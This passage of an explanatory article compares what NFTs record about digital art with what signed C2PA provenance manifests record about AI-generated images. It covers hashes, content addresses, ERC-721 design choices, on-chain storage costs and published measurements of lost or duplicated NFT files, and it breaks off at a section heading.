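# What NFTs certified about digital art, and whether signed provenance for AI-generated images has the same gap

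## Tokens, hashes, signatures and manifests

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is an entry on a blockchain, identified by a contract address and a number, that has one recorded holder at a time. Most NFTs refer to something outside the blockchain, often a digital image, and people trade the tokens as a way of trading digital art. The artist Kevin McCoy and the entrepreneur Anil Dash created the first known NFT in 2014. The market stayed small until 2021. It then peaked at $18 billion, according to *Non-Fungible Token Security* (Mell and Yaga, 2024), and one buyer paid $69.3 million for a single token. Prices later fell sharply. A token for the first tweet sold for $2.9 million in 2021 and drew a top bid of $280 at auction in April 2023.

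Proponents described NFTs as public certificates of authenticity or ownership. But the artwork was usually stored separately from the token, and the link between them could fail if the file disappeared, someone replaced it, or someone created a second token for the same image.

A provenance manifest, a newer kind of record than an NFT, is a digitally signed set of statements about how a media file was made and edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the leading specification and markets these records as Content Credentials. Among other uses, they mark AI-generated images. A few mechanisms, which the two kinds of record largely share, determine whether a manifest is more securely linked to its image than a token is to its artwork.

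### A token is a row in a shared ledger

A blockchain is a shared ledger, with many computers each holding a copy. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain how the copies stay consistent. Users submit signed transactions, and some of the computers gather these into blocks. Every block after the first contains a short value computed from the block before it. If someone altered an old entry, the value computed from its block would no longer match the one stored in the next block. To hide the change, they would have to rebuild all the later blocks faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

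The protection is strong but not absolute. In 2016 an attacker drained about $50 million from a program on Ethereum, the blockchain where the most common NFT standard originated. Most users then agreed to move to a new version of the chain that returned the money. But an ordinary entry on a large, busy blockchain is very hard to change, and the weaknesses of NFTs are mostly elsewhere.

A smart contract, which is code and data stored on the blockchain, keeps the entries for a set of NFTs. Many computers run the code and must all get the same result, so the contract cannot fetch a web page or inspect an image. It works only with the data that somebody passes to it.

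An NFT contract works like a table. Each row has a token number, the blockchain address of the current holder and, usually, a pointer to a file that describes the artwork. Creating a token, called minting, adds a row, and selling it changes the holder's address in that row. The token stays in the table, and the buyer's wallet stores only the contract's address and the token number.

Mell and Yaga call it a common misconception that an NFT is the asset itself. The buyer definitely owns the blockchain record, but terms outside the blockchain determine whether any legal right to the picture comes with it. The $69.3 million purchase did not include the copyright. Mell and Yaga describe most buyers as acquiring something like the right to autograph a digital work in a ledger, a right that other people may also hold.

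### Hashes, web addresses and content addresses

A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file's exact bytes. The same bytes always give the same hash, and any change to them gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of almost any size into 64 characters. Yaga and colleagues illustrate it with inputs a single byte long:

| Input | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
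| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b |
| 2 | d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35 |

The two values give no sign that the inputs are similar. There are 2^256 possible hashes, roughly 10^77, and an unlimited number of possible files, so some files must share a hash. Finding two that do would take about 2^128 attempts on average. At its 2015 rate of 300 quadrillion hashes per second, the whole Bitcoin network would have needed about 36 trillion years. Replacing a given image with a different one that has the same hash would be harder still, because one of the two files is already fixed.

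Comparing hashes is an excellent way to test whether two files are identical, but not whether two images look alike. Changing one pixel produces an unrelated hash, and so does saving a photograph again at slightly lower quality, even if no viewer could see the difference. Hashes are therefore useful for detecting tampering but not for recognising copies that have been altered or re-saved.

An address can identify a file by its location or by its contents. An ordinary web address specifies a server and a location on it, so whoever controls the server can replace the image without changing the address. A content address, or CID, is derived from the file's hash, so it identifies particular bytes wherever they are stored. Anyone who receives a file can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

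The best-known system of content addresses is the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a network of computers that share files directly with one another. *A Closer Look into IPFS* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The software cuts a file into chunks, by default of 256 kilobytes, and hashes each one. It then links the chunks in a tree, and the hash at the top serves as the address of the whole file. To fetch the file, a computer first requests it from its neighbours. If none responds within about a second, the computer searches a distributed index that matches content addresses with the computers offering those files. It then connects to one of those computers, downloads the chunks and checks them against their hashes.

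IPFS can retrieve a file only while at least one connected computer has a copy. If the last one deletes its copy or goes offline, the file's content address still correctly identifies it, but nobody can retrieve the file. IPFS does not promise permanent storage, so anyone who wants a file to stay available has to arrange for pinning, which means running a computer that keeps the file or paying a company to run one.

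Shi and colleagues tried to retrieve more than 4 million files whose addresses appeared in a year-old log from an IPFS gateway, a server that lets ordinary web browsers reach the network. About 20% of the NFT files were not available immediately. Many files in the sample arrived after repeated attempts over several days, so the figure measures unreliability more than permanent loss, although a small share of the whole sample never arrived within a week. The study also found that 50 providers, many of them in data centres, had supplied 95% of the files it retrieved, even though IPFS was designed to avoid reliance on a few companies.

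Such companies can leave the business. Infura, which supplies back-end services to blockchain applications, decided to close its IPFS service in 2026. According to the notice on MetaMask's *IPFS* page, uploads and pinning would end on 3 August and all access on 15 August. The notice urged customers to move their files to another provider first.

Moving files to a new provider takes some care, according to *Infura's IPFS Service is Shutting Down August 15, 2026* (2026), a guide from Filecoin, a storage network that hoped to win Infura's customers. A file's content address depends on how the software divided the file as well as on its bytes. If the new provider splits the same image into different chunks, the image gets a new address, while any token that refers to it still contains the old one. Customers can avoid this by copying the original chunks and their structure exactly.

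### What a signature proves

A digital signature relies on two mathematically related keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that is open to everyone. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from some data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. If even one byte of the data changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but that person could be a thief who copied the key.

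The address in an NFT's ownership record derives from a public key, and a user can generate as many key pairs as they like. Yaga and colleagues stress that the ledger has no way to link these keys to real people. Such links come from outside the ledger, for example when an artist posts an address on a personal website.

A certificate is a signed document in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a named party. Web browsers also rely on certificates. C2PA explains that, before issuing a website's certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name. For media files, C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust decisions on the signer's identity. The coalition also keeps its own list of acceptable certificate authorities because, C2PA (2025) argues, proving the origin of media is a different problem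 from securing websites.

The software or hardware that did the work typically signs with its own key, so the named party is often not the artist. The core specification leaves the identity of the people involved to optional extensions. A certificate may therefore show that a particular company's image generator signed a file without identifying the person who typed the prompt.

Signatures and certificates also don't make a statement true. Suppose a dishonest user gives an editing program a false description of where a picture came from, and the program signs it. The signature will verify, because the program's key did sign that description, and the certificate will correctly identify the program.

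A manifest combines a hash and a signature with statements about a file's origin and editing. The hash ties the statements to the file's exact bytes, and the signature protects both the statements and the hash. Software usually embeds the manifest in the image file. A compatible application that opens the image recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer's certificate authority on a trust list. A field in the manifest can identify an AI system as the source of the image. This doesn't require a blockchain, but the manifest has to stay with the image, and C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms and other services routinely remove or corrupt manifests when they process files. The specification therefore also allows software to find a stored copy of the manifest using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from how the image looks.

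### Two purposes and four checks

An NFT records who holds something and a manifest records how something was made, but people call both "provenance". Mell and Yaga list provenance among the properties of an NFT, meaning the token's chain of owners from its creation through every transfer. C2PA uses the word for the history of the content: where an image came from and what was done to it. A token linked to a forged picture can therefore have a complete and accurate chain of owners, and a manifest can describe every edit to a picture correctly without recording who owns it. These omissions are not faults, because the records have different purposes, but both have to be about a particular image, and four checks apply to that relationship.

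*Integrity* means that the record identifies one exact file, as it does when it contains a hash or a content address. If it contains only a plain web address, the image at that address can change while the record stays the same.

*Reachability* is whether a person can get from the record to the file, and from the file to the record. NFTs and signed manifests tend to fail in opposite directions. An NFT holder has the record but can lose access to the file if the server goes down or nobody pins the image. Someone who comes across a picture online has the file, but a platform may have stripped out its manifest. Better storage for artworks would help only with the first problem.

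The test for *uniqueness* is whether anything prevents a second valid record for the same file. A smart contract guarantees that each token has one holder, but an issuer can still sell several tokens for the same work, and a stranger can set up another contract that points to it. A marketplace could compare hashes to catch exact duplicates, but Mell and Yaga observe that altering a single pixel would defeat the comparison. Duplicates matter less for manifests in one respect, because an image can properly acquire a new manifest each time somebody edits it, whereas a second token may undercut what the first buyer thought they had paid for. Two manifests that give incompatible origins for the same picture are a more serious problem.

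The last check, *accuracy*, concerns whether the record is true and whether its maker was entitled to make it. Ledgers and signatures share a limit here. Yaga and colleagues describe it for blockchains as the oracle problem, meaning that a network can preserve whatever data people enter but may have no way to determine whether the data match events in the world. Anyone can create a token linked to anything, including another person's art. C2PA validation establishes that a manifest is well formed and untampered with, that it belongs to the file, and that its signer appears on a known trust list. It does not test whether the manifest's statements are true. To judge accuracy, a token's buyer has to rely on the seller and the marketplace, and a manifest's reader has to rely on whoever signed it.

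## What the NFT standards tie a token to

### The 2014 prototype

McCoy and Dash built their prototype in May 2014 at Seven on Seven, an annual New York event that pairs artists with technologists. Dash wrote in *Let's Do More* (2014) that the aim was to help artists verify that a digital work is an original. People were sharing images on sites such as Tumblr without crediting or paying the artists. A copied file is identical to its source, so nothing in the file could show which version came from the artist.

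McCoy and Dash used Namecoin, a blockchain designed for registering domain names. Each record cost about four cents, according to Vice's *A Bitcoin for GIFs Aims to Make Digital Art Ownable*. McCoy registered a GIF, and Dash bought it on stage for the four dollars he had on him. While building the system, they had already made a token for an animation called *Quantum*, and that token was later the subject of a lawsuit.

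Rhizome, the digital art organisation that ran the event, reports in *Another New World* that McCoy wrote four things to the blockchain: a link to the GIF, a hash of it, a link to a licence and a plain-English statement of ownership. If the link had later led to a different file, that file would not have matched the hash, so the substitution could have been detected. But the hash could not have helped anyone find the GIF if the server had closed.

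In *NFTs Weren’t Supposed to End Like This*, an article for The Atlantic, Dash (2021) explained that records on most blockchains were too small to hold an image. Many people had suggested storing a web address instead, or perhaps a mathematical compression of the work. "We took that shortcut because we were running out of time," he wrote. He complained that all the popular NFT platforms were still taking it seven years later, and that many of the links led to the websites of start-ups likely to fail within a few years.

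Later developers did not simply copy the prototype. Dash (2021) points out in *On "inventing NFTs"* that Ethereum did not exist yet, and that other people's ideas, before and after the demonstration, mattered as much to the spread of NFTs. The standard that most Ethereum NFTs follow kept the link from the 2014 record but has no place for the hash.

### From a token number to a picture

That standard is ERC-721. (ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comments.) Entriken, Shirley and colleagues (2018), in *ERC-721*, set out a list of functions that every NFT contract should offer, so that any wallet or marketplace could work with any contract. To display a token's picture, a wallet goes through these steps:

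1. It starts with the contract's address and the token's number. The number can be up to 256 bits long, and the contract must never change it.
2. It calls a function named ownerOf, which returns the blockchain address of the current holder. Every ERC-721 contract must have this function.
3. It calls tokenURI, which returns the address of a metadata file. This function belongs to an optional extension, so a token can comply with ERC-721 without referring to any file.
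4. It downloads the metadata file, a short text file that normally has three fields: a name, a description and the address of an image.
5. It downloads the image from that address and shows it to the user.

The blockchain protects only the first three steps. The two downloads happen outside the network, and ERC-721 gives the wallet no way to check them. Its metadata format includes advice on the image's width and proportions, but neither that format nor the list of functions includes a hash of the downloaded files.

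Entriken and colleagues wrote that the address "may" lead to a file in this format, and the format requires none of the three fields. An image address that is missing or no longer works is not necessarily a breach of the standard.

ERC-721 has no function that takes an image and returns a token, so someone who finds a picture online cannot query the blockchain to find out whether a token refers to it. An optional extension lets software list all the tokens in a contract, but the user must already know which contract to check.

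### What the standard leaves to the issuer

The standard by Entriken and colleagues uses words such as "must" and "may" with fixed technical meanings. A wallet developer can rely on what the standard requires of every contract, but not on what it only permits. Several properties that an art buyer might take for granted are optional or missing from the standard.

The ERC-721 standard does not guarantee that a token will always point to the same picture. The address that tokenURI returns "may be mutable". Entriken and colleagues gave the example of a token for a house, whose photograph and occupants naturally change. That flexibility makes sense for a house, but for a drawing it means that whoever controls the contract may be able to redirect the token to a different file. If the address is an ordinary web address, the server's owner can also replace the file without touching the contract,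 or show different pictures to different visitors, as the security engineer Moxie Marlinspike later demonstrated with his own token.

Entriken and colleagues left minting, the creation of tokens, out of the specification, so the author of each contract also decides who can create tokens, how many there can be and what they refer to. A contract can limit the number of its tokens, but no rule requires it to do so or to reject an address that an earlier token already uses.

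A token's name does not establish where it came from either. ERC-721 states that any contract can use the same name and symbol as another, and that how software should decide which contracts are well known is "outside the scope of this standard". A stranger can therefore set up a contract with the name of a famous collection and still comply fully with ERC-721.

CryptoKitties, a game in which players traded and bred cartoon cats, helps explain these choices. Rhizome traces the standard to the game's developers. They created the whole first generation of cats, and the game's contract limited how many they could release. A player who had the right contract therefore knew who had made the cats and that the developers could not flood the market. A separate licence let players own and sell their tokens, while the developers kept the copyright in the art.

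An open art market has many issuers, and buyers may have no licence to consult. Rhizome considers ERC-721 a step backward from the 2014 prototype, which had room for a definition of ownership. The criticism is fair, although issuers can still add a licence to the metadata file, where buyers can't rely on finding one.

### Why the picture stayed off the blockchain

Entriken and colleagues considered putting all of a token's metadata on the blockchain but rejected the idea as "too expensive". They gave no figures, though the cost is simple to calculate.

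Ethereum measures the work in a transaction in units called gas. The sender pays for the gas at a price quoted in gwei, which are billionths of an ether (ETH), the blockchain's currency. A contract keeps its data in slots of 32 bytes, and filling a new slot costs 20,000 gas. An image of one mebibyte (1 MiB, or 1,048,576 bytes) is an ordinary size for a digital picture, and storing it would take:

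1,048,576 ÷ 32 = 32,768 slots

32,768 × 20,000 = 655,360,000 gas

At 150 gwei, a price typical of busy periods in 2021, this comes to about 98 ETH. At 1 gwei it is 0.66 ETH.

The gas price has since fallen much further. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) reports a median of 0.062 gwei in a sample of transactions from 26 November 2026, when one ETH was worth about $1,692. At that exchange rate, 98 ETH is about $166,000, whereas storing the same image at 0.062 gwei would cost about $69. CoinLab puts the full charge for writing to a new slot at 22,100 gas, which would raise the cost to $76.

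A developer can also store the image on the blockchain more cheaply than in storage slots by saving it as if it were the code of a contract, which costs about 200 gas per byte. The NFT contract can then read it back. Ethereum limits the size of each contract, so the developer has to split a large image among several. Sending the image as data attached to a transaction is cheaper still. The network records the data, but contracts cannot read it afterwards, so tokenURI could not return the picture, and a viewer would have to know which transaction to look up.

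| Where the 1 MiB image goes | Gas at current charges | Cost at 0.062 gwei | Gas at planned charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage slots | 655 million | $69 | 3.2 billion |
| Contract code | 210 million | $22 | 1.6 billion |
| Data attached to transactions | 42 million | $4 | 67 million |

These totals leave out smaller charges, such as the charge for sending the bytes to a contract before it stores them. Sending currently costs 40 gas per byte for most bytes, and developers plan to raise that to 64, according to Ethereum's summary of its next upgrade.

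Charges for lasting storage would rise far more. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) proposes to charge 1,530 gas for each new byte and to count every new slot as 64 bytes, which would make a slot almost five times as expensive as it is now. Contract code would cost more than seven times as much. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) lists the proposal as scheduled for the Glamsterdam upgrade. Developers will try the upgrade on a public test network on 15 December 2026 but have not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). The effect in dollars is hard to predict because the upgrade should also let the network handle more transactions, which could lower the price of gas.

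Silva and colleagues want higher charges because a person who stores an image pays once, but the computers that maintain Ethereum's current state have to hold it from then on. In January 2026 that state took up about 390 GiB in one widely used program and was growing by about 326 MiB a day. Storing 326 images of 1 MiB each would equal about a day's growth for the entire network. Silva and colleagues expect the computers to start slowing down once the state reaches 650 GiB.

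Capacity is also a constraint. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide on Ethereum's website, gives a limit of 60 million gas per block and about 16.78 million per transaction. Storing one image in storage slots would take at least 40 transactions and the gas of about eleven blocks. A collection of 10,000 images, a common size during the boom, would fill every block for about 15 days at Ethereum's rate of one block every 12 seconds. It would cost nearly $700,000 even at the very low price of November 2026.

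Expense was a good reason for keeping pictures off the blockchain in 2018, and an even better one in 2021. It is now a weak reason for a single valuable picture, but still a strong one for large collections.

### Web links, content addresses and files on the blockchain

Under ERC-721, an issuer can connect a token to its picture in three main ways, which differ in who can change the picture and what has to keep working for it to stay available.

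| What the issuer provides | Who can change the picture | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| A plain web address | The owner of the server, and anyone who can edit the address in the contract | The server and its domain name |
| A content address | Anyone who can edit the address in the contract | At least one connected computer with a copy of the file |
| The file itself, on the blockchain | Anyone who can edit the data in the contract | The blockchain |

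In every row, whether the picture can change also depends on the contract's code. Even a token with a content address can end up with a different picture if the contract lets the issuer replace that address. An issuer can also store an image on the blockchain and keep the power to overwrite it. A buyer who wants a permanent picture needs to check that the contract has no function for changing it, but most art buyers can't read a contract's code.

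A token that uses addresses also depends on two of them, because tokenURI leads to the metadata file and the metadata file leads to the image. If the metadata file has a content address but its image field contains a plain web address, nobody can alter the metadata without changing its address, but the owner of the image server can still swap the picture. If only the image has a content address, whoever hosts the metadata can rewrite it to refer to a different image. The token is guaranteed to keep pointing to the same metadata and image only if both addresses are content addresses and the contract keeps the first one fixed.

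ERC-721 permits content addresses, usually on IPFS, but does not require them, although people often describe NFTs as if they generally used them. Entriken and colleagues considered peer-to-peer addresses, and rejected a scheme based on address templates partly because it would not work with them. But they left the choice to issuers, and the early issuers mostly chose plain web addresses. In *ERC-2477*, Sedlak, Entriken and Radomski (2020) reported that nearly every implementation they had found used plain web addresses. The one exception they named was The Sandbox, a virtual-world game with addresses on IPFS. Their survey was informal and predates the boom, but it shows that content addresses were never a built-in feature of NFTs. Researchers have since measured how many tokens use each design.

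Storing the file on the blockchain didn't need a new standard either. Sedlak and colleagues note that tokenURI can return a "data" address, a web address that contains the file itself instead of its location. The metadata can include the image in the same way. This suits small drawings stored as instructions for lines and shapes. A drawing of 4 kibibytes (4,096 bytes) fits in 128 slots, which take 2.56 million gas to fill. That would have cost 0.38 ETH at 150 gwei, and it costs about 27 cents at the November 2026 price.

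### Two proposals to protect the metadata

Sedlak and colleagues proposed ERC-2477 as a fix for tokens that use plain web addresses. It would add a function to the contract that returns a hash of the token's metadata file and the name of the hash function. A wallet would download the file, compute its hash and compare it with the hash from the contract. Web browsers already use a similar method, called Subresource Integrity, to check the files that a page loads from other servers.

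This would have restored only part of what the 2014 record had, because the hash covers the metadata file and not the picture. In the example file from Sedlak and colleagues, the image field contains a plain web address on an Amazon storage service. Whoever controls that storage account could replace the image, and the wallet's check would still succeed because the metadata file would be unchanged. An issuer could prevent this by putting a content address in the image field, but ERC-2477 would not require it.

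The proposal also protects holders against a hacker or a dishonest hosting company, because altered metadata no longer matches the hash. However, an issuer who controls the contract may be able to change the metadata and update the hash to match. Sedlak and colleagues made announcing such an update optional for each contract.

In *ERC-3569*, Papanikolas (2021) tried to restrain the issuer as well. His proposal would let a creator publish tokens, correct mistakes and then call a function named seal. The creator passes it a range of token numbers and the address of one file containing the metadata for all of them. The contract stores the address, marks the tokens as sealed and does not allow them to be sealed again. Sealing thousands of tokens in one step would be much cheaper than updating each one, and buyers could call another function to see whether a token was sealed.

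Sealing fixes an address but not always the file stored there. Papanikolas advised creators to use a decentralised storage system such as IPFS, but the contract would not check that they had. A creator could seal a plain web address, and the contract would report the token as sealed even though the server's owner could still change the file. Papanikolas left the check out deliberately so that the standard would work with future storage systems, and he expected buyers and marketplaces to inspect the address themselves. A file on IPFS lasts only as long as someone keeps a copy online, so his claim that "decentralized storage means permanence" is too optimistic about IPFS.

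The proposal also gives the sealed address a separate function from tokenURI and does not require the two to agree. A marketplace that still called tokenURI could therefore show one picture while the sealed file described another.

Ethereum's website labels both proposals "stagnant", its term for inactive drafts. Sedlak and colleagues mention one software toolkit, 0xcert, that supports ERC-2477. Without wide adoption, wallet developers have no reason to expect either function in a contract, and buyers can infer very little about the issuer's intentions from a missing hash or seal.

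### Copies that pass every technical check

A second token can point to the same picture even if the first token's metadata is well protected. Suppose an illustrator named Ana uploads a drawing to IPFS, then uploads a metadata file that contains the drawing's content address. The metadata file has its own content address, X. Ana sets up a contract and mints token 1, for which tokenURI returns X.

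Everything on the blockchain is public, so a stranger named Ben can read X from Ana's contract. He sets up a second contract, gives it the same name and symbol, and mints his own token 1 with the same address. He then offers it for sale. A careful buyer could run these checks on each token:

| Check | Ana's token | Ben's token |
|---|---|---|
| Does the contract have the functions that ERC-721 requires? | Yes | Yes |
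| Does ownerOf return exactly one holder? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the metadata file match its content address? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the image match its content address? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the combination of contract address and token number unique? | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the most likely to cause confusion. Entriken and colleagues call the combination of contract address and token number "a globally unique and fully-qualified identifier for a specific asset". The identifier is unique, so anyone who compares the contract addresses can tell Ana's token from Ben's. But many identifiers can refer to the same drawing. Ana could also mint token 2 with address X unless her contract prevents it, and her first buyer might object to that as much as to Ben's copy.

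A marketplace could find Ben's token by searching for repeated content addresses, but Ben can avoid that search by changing one pixel, which gives the drawing a new address without visibly changing it. He puts the new address in a new metadata file, which gets its own address, Y, and mints a third token that refers to Y. This token passes all the same checks and shares no address with Ana's.

Contracts can do a little better than this within ERC-721. Entriken and colleagues chose 256-bit token numbers partly because a hash fits into one, so Ana could use her drawing's hash as its token number. The number would then identify the exact file, with no need to trust a server or a metadata file. Her contract also could not contain a second token for that file, because token numbers cannot repeat within a contract. But Ben could still use the same hash as a token number in his own contract, and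 the one-pixel change would still produce a different number.

The ledger shows that Ana minted before Ben, which gives a buyer some help. But the earlier token is not always the artist's. Many artists post work online without minting it, so a stranger can mint it first, and a buyer then has no earlier token from the artist to compare. Rhizome mentions Rosa Menkman among the artists who discovered that other people had minted and sold their work without permission, in some cases under the artist's own name.

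Storing the drawing on the blockchain would not stop Ben either, because he could read the bytes from Ana's contract and store them in his own. He might not even have to pay for the storage, since his contract could fetch the drawing from Ana's whenever a wallet requested it. Finding the token from a copy of the picture would also remain as hard as before. On-chain storage would still be better than a link to a start-up's server. It would give Ana's token integrity, provided that her contract has no function for changing the data, and the holder could retrieve the drawing for as long as Ethereum runs.

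Storing a record on the blockchain would not make it accurate either. If Ben writes in his metadata that he made the drawing, no function in ERC-721 checks whether he did.

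## What measurements of NFTs in use found

ERC-721 lets issuers decide where to store a picture, whether its address can change and how many tokens can share it. In 2021, during the NFT boom, researchers began to measure what issuers had done. Each study measured NFTs at one point in time, and the studies counted different things, so their percentages often can't be compared, even when they look comparable.

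Das, Bose and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of the early studies, *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem*. In June, September and December 2021, they crawled listings on OpenSea, then the biggest NFT marketplace. They collected data on 12,215,650 tokens, about two-thirds of everything on the site.

Wang, Gao and Wei (2022), in *Do NFTs' Owners Really Possess their Assets?*, spent six months trying to follow the links from 6,234,141 tokens to their files. The tokens came from 12,353 Ethereum contracts that the website Etherscan had labelled as NFTs.

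In *Dude, where's my NFT?*, Balduf, Florian and Scheuermann (2022) studied only the 786 digital art tokens among the 1,000 OpenSea tokens with the highest last sale prices as of 1 August 2022.

### Where issuers stored the files

Most tokens depended on ordinary web servers during the boom. Das and colleagues found that 88.71% of image links and 80.69% of metadata links did not point to IPFS. Those figures leave out about 3.9 million tokens that had no image link because OpenSea hosted the picture. Including them, fewer than 8% of tokens had an image on IPFS.

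Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the tokens they studied, 77% had their metadata on central servers, and only 8% had it on IPFS or Arweave, a storage network that charges a single upfront fee. The split was less extreme by contract, with 5,862 using central servers and 2,385 using the two networks, because the contracts with the most tokens tended to use central servers. Several of these contracts belonged to games.

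A few companies hosted much of this material. Wang and colleagues report that ten domains held 79.04% of the centrally hosted tokens, but the shares in their list of the ten largest hosts add up to 62%. The game Gods Unchained hosted the most tokens (613,328), followed by Amazon's cloud service (496,512). Three marketplaces (OpenSea, Nifty Gateway and Mintable) accounted for half of the contracts that used central hosting. Buyers of tokens from small collections therefore often depended on a marketplace to keep the metadata online.

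Some collections also kept the metadata and the image in different kinds of storage. Wang and colleagues found 48 collections with metadata on IPFS or the blockchain but images only on central servers. They call this practice deceptive, although links alone can't show what an issuer intended. At least 287 collections did the reverse, with metadata on a server and images on IPFS or Arweave. In both cases, the picture could be replaced.

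Expensive art was much better protected. Of the 786 tokens that Balduf and colleagues studied, 412 had both metadata and artwork on the blockchain, 254 had both on IPFS, and 79 had both on ordinary cloud servers. The sample came from only 51 contracts, so a few famous collections strongly influenced these totals.

Balduf and colleagues also read the contracts by hand, which changed the result. Some of the works were generative art, pictures that a computer program draws. The program could be on the blockchain even if the token's image link led to a ready-made copy of the picture on a web server. An automated crawl that followed the link would have counted such a work as centrally hosted.

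IPFS later became the usual choice for new contracts. In *Are NFTs Ready to Keep Australian Artists Engaged?*, Li, Yecies and colleagues (2025) searched about two years of Ethereum blocks, ending in late 2024, and identified 43,810 ERC-721 contracts. Among the contracts with metadata stored off the blockchain, 66% used IPFS or Arweave. The same calculation gives 29% for the contracts in Wang and colleagues' older sample. Both percentages count a contract with one token the same as a contract with 10,000, so they are a better measure of how issuers store metadata than of how many buyers are affected.

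*Hidden Risks* (Salem, 2024) found a more even split in a smaller snapshot of the top-selling OpenSea collections, with 39% of the metadata on IPFS, 32% on central servers and 26% on the blockchain.

Issuers could have made plain web links safer by recording a hash of each file in the contract, but Wang and colleagues report that few did. They attribute this to cost, calculating that storing 1,000 hashes at a gas price of 150 gwei would take 3 ETH. The ETH figure is correct, but they convert it to $79,815, which is nearly nine times too high. Balduf and colleagues report that the developers of CryptoPunks, a collection of small pixel portraits, spent 4.05 ETH, or about $12,205, to put their images on the blockchain in August 2021. At that exchange rate, 3 ETH was worth about $9,000, or $9 per token. At November 2026 gas and ether prices, storing all 1,000 hashes would cost about $2.

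### How many tokens led to a file

Wang and colleagues counted what they could retrieve at each step from the token to the artwork.

| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6,234,141 | |
| Links to metadata | 5,846,287 | 93.78% |
| Metadata files | 4,566,766 | 78.11% |
| Links to images or other artwork | 3,992,859 | 87.43% |
| Artwork files | 2,851,894 | 71.42% |

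The researchers retrieved files for 45.75% of the tokens, but the rest of the art had not necessarily vanished. Gods Unchained, a game that was still running normally, accounted for nearly half of the losses between the metadata links and the metadata files because none of its 613,328 links worked. Without it, the overall retrieval rate would have been 51%.

Some failures also came from the method of retrieval. When Wang and colleagues tested 100,000 IPFS links, each of four public gateways fetched between 93% and 96% of the files, and the four together fetched about 98%.

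The study's best-known result, that the files of 3,118 contracts (25.24%) were not accessible, is misleading. Almost all of these contracts seem to have been empty, so they had no pictures to lose. The figure equals the full 12,353 contracts minus the 9,235 that had token links, and it is close to the number of contracts that contained no tokens, 3,123.

Of the 9,235 contracts with token links, Wang and colleagues retrieved every file for 5,010 (54%), some files for 843 (9%) and none for 3,382 (37%). But 2,746 of those 3,382 had an empty value where a link should have been, and another 177 had something other than a link, usually the artwork itself. The remaining 459, or 5% of all 9,235, had real links that all failed.

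The counts reported by Wang and colleagues don't support their statement that only 33.77% of the files in decentralised storage could be fully retrieved. Of the contracts whose files could all be retrieved, 33.77% used IPFS or Arweave. The same counts give full retrieval rates of 79% for contracts on IPFS or Arweave and 80% for those on central servers. Retrieval failed completely for 11% of contracts on the decentralised networks and 5% of those on central servers.

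Das and colleagues found that 3.91% of the images on IPFS and 9.04% of the metadata files disappeared between June and December 2021. To avoid counting temporary failures, they classified a file as inaccessible only after three failed attempts within 15 days. At the images' rate of loss, about a third would be gone after five years, but six months of data is too little to support a forecast.

Das and colleagues found that the image links of 32.30% of the tokens in their sample did not work. For 68.21% of those tokens, OpenSea still displayed its own saved copy of the image. These copies preserved pictures that wallets could no longer fetch from the original address, but they also meant that a buyer on OpenSea might not have noticed the original file was missing.

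Few computers offered the files on IPFS, even for expensive art. Balduf and colleagues searched the network's index every six hours for a week, looking for providers of the metadata and artwork behind the 254 tokens that relied on IPFS. Half of the content addresses had fewer than ten providers over the week, and the search found none for 33. The files at those 33 addresses may still have been available. Balduf and colleagues had failed to retrieve the metadata of only seven tokens in an earlier test, and they suspect that the index misses some providers that a direct request to neighbouring computers would find.

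### Why the loss rates differ

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tokens with a retrievable file | 45.75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Contracts with token links for which every file was retrievable | 54% |
| Das and colleagues | Tokens with a broken image link | 32.30% |
| Das and colleagues | IPFS images that disappeared in six months | 3.91% |
| Li and colleagues | Image links that returned an image | 83% |

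A count of tokens gives large collections the most weight, so one game can shift the total by several percentage points. A count of contracts gives an abandoned test as much weight as a collection with thousands of buyers. Li and colleagues call contracts "tokens" and appear to have checked one metadata file for each, so their 83% is closer to a count of contracts. That figure also covers only the image links they found. They retrieved images for 31% of the 43,810 contracts they started with, partly because many returned no usable metadata.

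Failed retrieval and loss over time are also different measures. A link that never worked, perhaps because the issuer left it blank, counts as a failed retrieval but not as a loss. The 3.91% from Das and colleagues and the 45.75% from Wang and colleagues can both be right, because the first covers only images on IPFS during half a year, while the second includes every problem that had accumulated since each token was created.

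The rate of disappearance is the more useful number for a buyer worried about the next few years, but it has the least data behind it. Reports of security incidents don't supply that data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, gathered 142 NFT security incidents from 213 industry reports and 18 academic papers. None involved a missing file or altered metadata, although the academic papers discussed both problems. A picture can be offline for months before anybody looks for it, so its loss is less likely to be reported than a theft.

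Crawlers also can't detect whether a missing file survives somewhere else. The artist or a collector may still have a copy. If the token contains a content address, anyone with such a copy can check that it matches the original and put it back online.

Baudry, Bezklynska and Monperrus (2026), in *fx(hash)*, showed that content addressing can work well on a large scale. They archived the programs behind 28,193 generative artworks from fx(hash), a platform that closed in August 2026, and recomputed the content address of each. For 27,782 works (98.5%), the result exactly matched the address on the blockchain. Another 93 had small discrepancies that the researchers could explain, such as a missing folder or changed file permissions. The remaining 318 copies may well be genuine, but they can't be verified from the tokens because their contracts recorded only a plain web address.

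### Links and pictures that changed

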